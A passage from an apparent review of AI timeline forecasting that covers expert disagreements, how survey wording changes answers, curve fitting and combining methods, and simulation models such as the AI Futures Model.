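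Early arrival would then need a sudden acceleration. The usual candidate is a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing many more chips. Erdil doubts this because a researcher's job is messier than writing code, and because progress also depends on experiments and real-world data. He admits these arguments are "not very strong", and gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, software progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

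The figure of 20 years also comes from an estimate of computing power. Erdil expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the human brains it replaces. He calculates that, at current trends in chip prices, spending $10 trillion a year would in 20 years buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. In late 2024, all of NVIDIA's data centre chips had less than a thousandth of the computing power of all human brains.

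Later evidence has mostly gone against the early part of this forecast. Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% over about the first half of 2026, and that the rental price of a 2022 NVIDIA chip had risen by 50% since December. But internet revenue also looked unstoppable in the 1990s. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, by a small margin. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of an imminent slowdown, but it is weaker evidence about a bottleneck that would appear only in the 2030s.

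Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has since moved his median for full automation to 2040, about five years earlier than in 2025 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He also puts the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10–20%, or about 3–7% a year, compared with about 1% a year in his old estimate. The definitions differ a little, but his left tail seems to have grown much more than the shift in his median suggests. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at over 50%.

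Erdil's dates also depend on the milestone. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he suggested a median of around 30 years or more until economic growth stays above 5% a year for a couple of years.

### Wide distributions and what to do with them

In *Broad Timelines*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, Toby Ord argues that disagreements like the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil should make everyone's distribution wide. Someone with a narrow range must think that equally well-informed people are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, although among equals that happens about half the time. Many of the experts also have wide distributions. Ord compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil for AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal.

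The first argument is a good reason to reject a narrow curve, but it doesn't settle how wide the curve should be. Experts read one another's work and can all make the same mistake, so even the full range of their views may be too narrow. In an interview with Wiblin published in August 2026, Ord kept his 2038 median for transformative AI (TAI) but could not rule out arrival within nine months.

Ord wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results. A book, for example, needs about five years to have an effect. Ord gives TAI about a 20% chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. A new research field or organisation can take longer to have an effect, but it can also grow for decades if AI comes late.

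Ryan Greenblatt replied that he agreed with much of this, but that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thinks each hour of work aimed at early arrival does more good, because fewer people are doing it, it has to fit a world closer to today's, and he expects early arrival to be more dangerous. He argues that such work usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work designed for late arrival adapts less well if AI comes early.

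A rough calculation shows how much that last point matters. Suppose a project for late arrival is worth 1 if AI comes after five years and nothing if it comes sooner. With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, its expected value is 0.8. A project that helps only if AI comes early must be worth 4 in that case to match it. If the early project keeps a value of 0.5 when AI comes late, it needs to be worth only 2 when AI comes early. With Greenblatt's 50%, the two thresholds fall to 1 and 0.5, though the two men use different milestones, so their probabilities are not strictly comparable. They could agree on the whole curve and still choose different projects if they disagreed about leverage, which the curve doesn't measure.

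Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the work should aim at making a good future better, which may have more leverage when timelines are long. He also says that deferring to other experts widens his distribution, moving his median later but also raising his probability of very early arrival.

### Which percentile a decision needs

Some decisions depend on whether AI arrives by a fixed date. The decision about Ord's book, for example, requires only the probability of arrival within five years, not the usual percentiles. For decisions about when to be ready, the right percentile depends on how bad it would be to be ready too early or too late.

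Take a government that needs an emergency plan. Keeping the plan ready costs a per year, and having no plan once AI has arrived costs b per year. Putting off the plan for another year saves a if AI has not arrived, which has probability 1 − F(t), and costs b if it has, which has probability F(t). Delay stops being worthwhile when

F(t) = a / (a + b)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the government should be ready by the 10th-percentile arrival year. This usually applies to security measures and emergency powers, because their burden is small compared with the damage they might prevent. The probability that advanced AI never arrives hardly affects that date, so a minister who doubts it will ever arrive may need the plan almost as soon as one who is sure it will. Ord compares officials who pick whichever credible date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano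 has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

The median is the right year to plan for when acting a year too early is as bad as acting a year too late. This might be true of a school system that wants to replace its curriculum only once and would waste about as much either way.

The 90th percentile matters when preparation is expensive and a delay does little harm, or when something has to last until AI arrives. For example, a fund for an independent safety inspectorate has a 50% chance of running out too soon if it lasts only until the median arrival date. If the forecast gives a 20% probability that AI never arrives, there is no 90th percentile to plan for, so the inspectorate needs a permanent source of income.

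## From a few answers to one curve: asking, fitting and combining

Few people have a probability ready for every year of the century, so surveys of AI researchers collect a few points from each person, usually three. The analysts then fit a curve to each person's points and combine the curves into one. A forecaster working alone goes through only the first two steps. Some of the choices made along the way move the final dates by decades.

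Most of the evidence comes from surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported answers that 352 researchers gave in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used 296 answers, most of them from 2019. The largest survey, in October 2023, received answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those it reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported these answers and compared them with a similar survey from 2022.

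### Two ways to ask

In a fixed-year question, respondents give the probability that the milestone arrives by a set date, such as 20 years from now. In a fixed-probability question, they give the year by which the milestone has a set chance of arriving, such as 50%. Both answers are points on the same curve F(t), so a consistent person would give the same curve either way.

People who are asked to name a date for a given probability expect AI sooner than people who are asked for the probability by a given year. The 2023 survey used the demanding version of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues gave each format to a random half of the respondents. The fixed-probability group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, or about 2040, and the fixed-year group's reached 50% after 34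 years, or about 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The earlier surveys found the same effect. A regression by Grace and colleagues on the 2016 answers implies that fixed-probability questions shortened the forecast time to a 50% chance by about 29%. For 2019, Zhang and colleagues report a 57% reduction, but their coefficient is −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which is a reduction of about 43%.

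The wording of the question also affects answers about narrower milestones. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) looked at the raw 2023 answers about automating the work of retail salespeople. When asked for the chance of this by 2043, respondents gave a median answer of 50%. When asked for the year with a 50% chance, only about 15% of respondents named 2043 or later.

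Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so the surveys weight the two equally. A forecaster working alone can check one against the other. For example, someone who names 2043 as their 50% date can wait a week, estimate the chance of arrival by 2043 without looking at their curve, and see whether the answer is near 50%.

The answer format also affects how many people answer "never". Müller and Bostrom's survey had a "never" box, and 16.5% of people ticked it when asked for the year with a 90% chance of HLMI. The 2023 survey had only a text field meant for a number. Anyone who thought the probability would never get that high had to type "never" or "infinity", which the analysts recorded as 100,000,000 years. Adamczewski gives the mean answer to the 90% question as about 457,000 years, so at most about one answer in 200 can have been "never". If anything, "never" should have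 been more common in 2023, because that survey's definition of HLMI was harder to meet. The two surveys reached different kinds of people, which may explain part of the drop, but it is safer to ask directly for the probability that HLMI never arrives.

### Tasks and occupations

The wording of the milestone made an even larger difference. Some respondents were asked about "full automation of labour" instead of HLMI. Full automation of labour is the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the median answers from 2023, before any curve fitting.

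| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

In every survey that included both questions, respondents put full automation much later than HLMI. It should come no later, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Different people got the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result.

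| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | Full automation, 10% | Full automation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after people had answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. Some people may also have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations. Others may have given the date when employers would replace their staff, although the question came with an instruction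 to consider only feasibility.

Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues extended that progress at a constant rate and got a median of 19 years until human level, compared with 24 years from the direct question about tasks and 93 from the one about occupations. The 19-year estimate covers only each respondent's own area, so its milestone should be the easiest of the three to reach.

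These effects are a good reason to be wary of any single date from the surveys. They matter less for comparisons over time, because the surveys kept nearly the same wording. In the table above, the 50% date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier from 2016 to 2023, but the 10% date moved two years later.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

Three points are not yet a forecast for every year. They can't even be compared directly with the other format's answers, which cover different dates and probabilities. The surveys deal with this by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's answers. If t is the number of years since the survey, the gamma curve is

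F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

The shape k controls how the probability rises and falls over time. The scale θ stretches the curve, so doubling θ doubles the number of years to every percentile. Γ(k) is the constant that makes the total probability 1.

Suppose a person's answers are the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at the times t₁, t₂ and t₃. The method of least squares picks the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

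(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

Someone who gave the median answers for HLMI would put its probability at 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 almost fits these answers, giving 10%, 50% and 88%. The same curve gives 24% within 10 years and 81% within 40, but the median answers to the fixed-year questions for those dates were 10% and 50%.

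A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that about half of the fits were acceptable or better, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In one of the worst, a respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a later arrival, or of none, from 10% to 0.02%.

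Least squares allows this because it counts a miss of ten percentage points the same everywhere on the curve. Going from 90% to 99.98% costs about as much as going from 50% to 60%, though it is a much bigger change of mind. Adamczewski recommends minimising the log loss instead:

−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

The miss at 90% raises the log loss above its minimum by about 26 times as much as the miss at 50% does.

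Fitting a gamma curve also adds assumptions that the respondent never stated. The curve always rises to 1, which implies that the milestone will eventually arrive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, and warn readers to bear it in mind when looking at the far right of their curves. The yearly risk can also move in only one direction, towards a constant level of about 1/θ. In the example, it climbs from zero towards 6% a year. A forecaster can't use a gamma curve to express a danger period in the 2030s followed by lower risk, as Cotra expected in 2022, or a forecast with two separate peaks.

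Adamczewski tried two other curves: the Weibull distribution, a standard curve with two adjustable numbers, and the generalised gamma, which has three but still doesn't seem able to match every set of three answers. He preferred his own "flexible" distribution, a smooth curve through all the points. Its details are proprietary, but he published the fitted curves. Zhang and colleagues also used local smoothing, which fits one curve to everyone's points at once without assuming a particular formula. The never mass can't be learned from any of these curves without asking forecasters about it. If a forecaster gives a never mass q, the simplest way to include it is to fit the curve G(t) from the earlier formula and multiply it by 1 − q.

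Replacing the gamma with the flexible curves, or least squares with log loss, hardly changed the survey's combined forecast. With hundreds of respondents, the many adequate fits outweigh the bad ones. A lone forecaster has no other fits to offset a bad one, so they should check that the fitted curve passes through the numbers they actually believe.

### Combining several people's curves

The simplest rule is to average everyone's probabilities at each date. For n forecasters with curves F₁ to Fₙ,

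F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Statisticians call the result a mixture. It is the curve you would draw if you thought one of the forecasters was right but had no idea which. The weights can be unequal, as when a modeller trusts one version of a model more than another. The researcher surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 all used equal weights.

Another rule is to take the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds instead of averaging their probabilities. You convert each probability p to odds of p / (1 − p), multiply the odds of all n forecasters together, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability.

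Suppose forecaster A gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2040 and forecaster B gives 60%. Averaging the probabilities gives 35%. Their odds are 1/9 and 3/2, and the geometric mean of these is the square root of 1/6, or 0.408. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.408 / 1.408, or about 29%. The second row below extends the example to 2060.

| By | A | B | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
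|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 10% | 60% | 35% | 29% |
| 2060 | 40% | 90% | 65% | 71% |

Compared with averaging, the odds method gives a lower probability of arrival by 2040 and a higher one by 2060. Its curve is therefore steeper between those years, with 42% of the probability falling there instead of 30%.

The difference comes from how each method treats extreme answers. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters at 1% and 10%. If the first drops to 0.1%, the average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop makes sense if the first forecaster has strong evidence for the lower number, but less sense if they are merely overconfident. A single answer of 0% also makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the others think. In the 2023 survey, at least 15% of respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years answered 0%,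 so the method fails on this data.

The usual fix is to cap extreme answers before combining them, for example by raising everything below 1% to 1%. But the result depends heavily on the cap. Adamczewski found that capping at odds of about 1 to 10 in either direction gave roughly the same curve as plain averaging. He considers such a tight cap hard to defend when the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

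The median is less sensitive to extremes. You can take the median of everyone's probabilities for each year, or the median of everyone's years for each probability. Adamczewski found that both give the same curve and suspected that this was a theorem. It is easy to prove for an odd number of continuous, steadily rising curves. The median probability for 2040 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of the forecasters give at least 30% for 2040. That is the same as more than half of them reaching 30% by 2040, so the median date for 30% is 2040 or earlier.

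Averaging the years themselves works badly because a few very late dates, or one "never", would determine the result. The means in Müller and Bostrom's survey have the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues used a different kind of median for the 2019 survey. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, then took the median of the shape parameters and the median of the scale parameters separately. The combined forecast is the gamma curve with those two medians, which may not match any one person's pair. They cite evidence from other forecasting studies that this method is more accurate than averaging, and say that outliers affect it less. The milestone that year was a milder version of HLMI, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their curve was steeper than the average of the same answers, but both reached 50%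 at about 2060.

#### Which method shows disagreement

Suppose five forecasters are nearly certain that AI will arrive in about 10 years, give or take a year or two, and five others are nearly certain that it will take about 70 years. The average of their curves climbs to 50% after about a decade, stays flat for nearly sixty years and then climbs to 100%, so both groups' views remain visible. The median-parameters method gives a single smooth curve centred about 40 years away, even though all ten forecasters think arrival around then is almost impossible. Taking the median of the probabilities has a different problem, which is that an eleventh forecaster joining either group would move the combined curve almost entirely to that group's date.

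Something like this happened with full automation in the 2023 survey. Adamczewski found that, for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near 0 and another gave probabilities near 1.

Averaging keeps this kind of disagreement in the width of the curve. As long as everyone's expected date is finite,

variance of the mixture = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their mean dates

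The first term measures how unsure each person is, and the second measures how much they disagree. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, each accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The mixture adds the two together, so its width doesn't show which is larger. The combined probability for a single date shows even less, because forecasts of 10% and 60% average 35%, and so do two forecasts of 35%. To see the disagreement, readers need the individual curves, or at least their spread, next to the combined one.

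Averaging seems the better default for timelines, even though it can produce a very long tail. A steeper curve can be the better forecast when people have separate evidence. If ten people have each found different evidence that AI will arrive late, together they should be more confident than any one of them, and an average can't be more confident than the most confident person. But AI forecasters mostly read the same papers and follow the same trends, and the wording effects suggest that many of their opinions are not firm.

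### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey

Adamczewski wrote new code for the 2023 data and changed the published analysis in four ways. He pooled the answers to the task and occupation questions, giving each question equal weight, and took the median of the individual curves instead of the average. He also used his flexible curves instead of the gamma distribution and showed how widely individual respondents differed. The table compares his combined forecast with the results of the original method, which he ran separately for each question.

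| Analysis | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(For occupations, the published 50% date is 2116.)

Pooling the questions accounts for most of the move in the 50% date, from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski applied his other changes to each question separately, the 50% dates stayed close to the original ones. Switching to the median matters more at the ends of the curve. In the original analysis, the 20% and 80% dates are 79 years apart for tasks and 792 years apart for occupations. In the new one they are 55 years apart, and the 80% date is earlier than in either of the original curves. The median doesn't depend on how late the most sceptical respondents' dates are, so the long right tail disappears.

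Adamczewski rates the numerical effect of switching to the median as high, but his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He says he chose the median because it gives the same result for years and probabilities. He has high confidence in the flexible curves, but they make a minimal difference. The 80% date of 2103 therefore rests mainly on the use of the median, which he hardly defends.

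He is moderately confident in pooling the two questions. He expects one headline number to spread whatever the researchers do, and thinks publishing two lets people pick the one they prefer. Of the 20 papers he checked that cite the study, seven reported at least one of the two results. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one also gave the later date, for occupations.

The objection to the pooled date, 2073, is that it doesn't correspond to any question respondents were asked. If some of them took "occupations" to mean actual replacement of workers, the pooled curve mixes two milestones that a good forecast would keep separate. Adamczewski replies that the original analysis already merges two question formats that give very different results, so anyone who objects to pooling should separate those too. That is a fair point, but the two formats at least ask about the same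 event. It seems better to publish both curves side by side, and to mention the other wherever one appears alone.

Adamczewski's strongest recommendation is to show the spread of individual opinion around the combined curve. The original charts had a narrow band that showed how precisely the survey had measured the average opinion. A casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion, which is far wider. A band covering 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole chart, so he shades the middle half, from the 25th to the 75th percentile of respondents. For 2048, where the combined figure is 20%, that band runs from 1% to 60%. For 2103, where it is 80%, the band runs from 25% to 100%.

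In text, he would replace the median year with two points, saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. If there is room, he would add the range of opinion for each date. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, plans to use his code for future rounds.

### Panel and platform forecasts up to 2026

The 2023 survey is now three years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, provides more recent answers. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports those from April and May 2026.

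The milestone was a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This milestone is similar to TED-AI, but the system must also be on sale, affordable and widely recognised, and each requirement could delay the date.

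The institute first asked experts for the chance that this would happen before 2100, and then for the year if it did. This avoids assuming, as the gamma curve does, that the milestone is certain to arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming arrival before 2100, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two puts the unconditional median at about 2057. These unconditional figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

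| Source | Date of forecast | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey | October 2023 | HLMI: every task | 2047 |
| Researcher survey | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI by the platform's own criteria | About 2033 |

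The Metaculus figure is the one Sarma and colleagues report. Grace and colleagues give the platform's median as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Part of the gap between Metaculus and the expert panel comes from the platform's easier criteria. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that every group had moved to earlier dates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

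In the same LEAP round, experts answered a fixed-year question about AI's impact by dividing their probability for 2040 among levels on a scale of technological importance. On average, they gave 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level above it, comparable to the rise of humans. These add up to a 35% chance of something close to transformative AI by 2040, well above the roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. This gap doesn't show whether experts expect AI to transform society before a majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists, because the 35% comes from averages and the 20% from medians, and a minority giving very high probabilities can pull an average well above the median.

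LEAP has also had a wording problem. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. The institute reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 30% of the panel to call it rapid, should have answered 30% for "rapid" while giving it a probability of zero. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute later corrected the wording of its report but maintained that the main findings stood. The AGI question also depends on a vote, but it asks for the chance that a majority will agree, so its answers are probabilities.

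Even the 2026 answers were soon out of date. The panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In eighteen days, the record had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of December.

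## From a model to a curve: simulation and judgement

A forecaster can guess the quantities that determine the arrival date, such as how fast AI is improving and how good it has to become, and calculate the date from those instead of guessing it directly. One set of guesses gives one date. To get a curve, the forecaster repeats the calculation many times with different guesses and counts the runs in which AI has arrived by each year. When new data comes in, they can change one guess and rerun the calculation, which is quicker than polling a panel.

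### One date by hand

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published a model with only three inputs, which they consider the best simple way to forecast the Automated Coder (AC). It uses the coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster software engineers at the leading AI companies work because they have AI. A speed-up of 1 would mean that AI makes no difference, so the model follows the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady pace. If u is the speed-up today, U is the speed-up that corresponds to AC, and d is the doubling time in months, then

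months until AC = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 at AC. The excess over a speed-up of 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, these take about 21 months, which runs from mid-August 2026 to May 2028.

All three inputs involve judgement. For today's speed-up, Kokotajlo had a METR study that found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, a survey of Anthropic's staff in which the average answer was 4, and a private estimate of 1.7 from Ryan Greenblatt for AI research work as a whole. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

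The doubling time comes from two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, in which the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4. Its excess over 1 grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the later survey was about Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised this to 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the true figure was longer. The surveys are also hard to compare, since the earlier result is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

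The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months until AC | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 4 months | 17.0 | January 2028 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 29.7 | February 2029 |
| Speed-up today of 4 | 13.3 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today of 1.2 | 32.8 | May 2029 |
| AC needs a speed-up of 10 | 15.8 | December 2027 |
| AC needs a speed-up of 32 | 24.8 | September 2028 |

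Doubling times of 4, 5 and 7 months correspond to 3, 2.4 and 1.7 doublings a year. These rates are almost evenly spaced, but the fastest brings AC about four months earlier than the middle one does, while the slowest delays it by more than eight. Symmetric uncertainty about the pace therefore gives a longer tail on the late side, as it did in Erdil's revenue forecast.

The speed-up at AC has a limited effect because the formula takes its logarithm. Raising the speed-up from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

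### From one date to a curve

The standard method for turning uncertain inputs into a curve is Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each input.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Calculate the arrival date from those values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. For each year, count the share of runs in which the milestone has arrived.

That share is the forecast:

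F(t) ≈ (number of runs with arrival in or before year t) / (total number of runs)

Nine runs are enough to show how it works. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 7 months, today's speed-up is equally likely to be 1.5, 2 or 3, and AC needs a speed-up of 20. The nine combinations give these dates:

| Speed-up today | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 5 months | Doubling in 7 months |
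|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | September 2027 | December 2027 | July 2028 |
| 2 | January 2028 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 1.5 | May 2028 | October 2028 | September 2029 |

Two of the nine dates fall before the end of 2027, so F(2027) is 22%. Seven fall before the end of 2028, so F(2028) is 78%. The median is May 2028, eight months after the earliest date and more than fifteen months before the latest.

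This curve reaches 100% in 2029, which is absurdly confident, because its inputs leave out everything that could stop the trend, such as a fall in investment or a kind of coding work that AI can't learn. More runs would make the curve smoother, but its width would still depend on the forecaster's inputs. With N runs, the random error in the share of runs, F, with arrival by a given year is about √(F(1 − F)/N), so at 50% it is 5 percentage points for 100 runs and half a point for 10,000.

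Some runs in a larger simulation will end before reaching the milestone. They belong in the right tail, and the forecaster has to judge how many of them would never reach it.

### Choosing distributions for the inputs

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model that Thomas Kwa built in about 15 hours. It has eight parameters and includes the feedback loop that the three-input model leaves out, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Its main equation gives the rate at which software becomes more efficient:

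dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. As f rises, the same researchers are spread over fewer tasks. Each remaining task gets twice as many people when f is 50%, and a hundred times as many when f is 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as C × S grows, so better software automates more research, which in turn helps improve the software.

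Kwa gave the uncertain parameters triangular distributions, in which the probability rises linearly to a peak and then falls linearly to zero. For example, he set the range for f in January 2026 at 25% to 50%, and the range for β at 0.3 to 1. The median date for 99% automation of AI research was 2032. He then varied one parameter at a time while still drawing the others at random. Higher values of β and slower automation delayed the date most. The balance between labour and computing power made little difference, because both grow quickly in the model.

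A triangular distribution rules out every value beyond its end points, so a forecaster who sets the range too narrowly excludes surprises. Lognormal and log-uniform distributions suit quantities whose estimates could be wrong by a large factor. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* includes a number for how quickly trained judges can tell AI-written text from real text. After an internal poll, the modellers gave it a lognormal distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. The median is about 5.4 times the 15th percentile, and the 85th percentile is about 5.4 times the median. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses log-uniform distributions, which treat equal ratios as equally likely. One of its inputs, a measure of the returns to software research, ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2,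 which is three times the bottom of the range and a third of the top.

The forecaster also has to decide whether the inputs are correlated. If very early arrival requires two inputs to be unusually favourable, and each has a 10% chance of that, then 1% of runs arrive very early when the inputs are independent, and 10% do when they are always favourable together. Kwa drew his original parameters independently. AI Futures Project linked the speed at which AI improves at coding to the speed at which it improves at choosing research directions, because if one kind of improvement is easy, the other probably is too.

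### The AI Futures Model

These models descend from Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, and counted better algorithms as extra computing power. The combined quantity is called effective compute. Tom Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model added the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project kept both ideas but stopped basing its estimates on the brain, because it thought that by 2025 the trends in AI abilities were better evidence.

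Its AI Futures Model, published in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, has 33 parameters by METR's count. Each run simulates a leading AI company whose computing power and staff grow along set paths. The simulation has three stages.

In the first stage of the model, AI takes over more and more of the coding, until it becomes an Automated Coder (AC). Experiments get done faster, so software improves and effective compute grows, though the computing power available for experiments limits the gain. In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers, passing through Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) on the way to superintelligence. This last stage can take months, or progress can stall until more chips are available. The outcome depends largely on whether research taste improves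 faster than new ideas become harder to find.

#### Three ways to decide when coding is automated

One input to the simulation is the amount of effective compute needed to reach AC. In December 2025 this estimate came from extending METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and choosing the task length at which AI would count as AC.

The result depends heavily on whether successive doublings get easier. Suppose AI can do three-hour tasks today, AC needs sixteen more doublings, to tasks that take about a century of full-time work, and the next doubling takes five months. If every later doubling takes just as long, AC is 80 months away. If each takes 5% less time than the one before, AC is 56 months away, and if each takes 10% less, 41 months. In the full model, the slower cases take even longer because growth in computing power and staff slows after about 2030. According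 to METR, this parameter alone can move AC from 2028 to 2049.

This parameter can't be measured directly. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says he compared how hard it seems to go from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks with how hard it is to go from one minute to five. He did this before checking what his answers implied for the parameter, and he also gave some weight to fitting past data. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, he chose a 10% reduction per doubling because it seemed reasonable.

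The August revision added two alternatives, one of which uses the coding speed-up, as in the three-input model. The forecaster enters today's speed-up and its doubling time, and the simulation calculates the effective compute at which AI could replace all human coders. The speed-up grows close to exponentially at first but accelerates near AC, because AI eventually becomes able to do every coding task.

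The other method uses revenue. AI Futures Project found that the leading AI developer's annual revenue had risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The forecaster extends that relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the group expected a slowdown and used median growth rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

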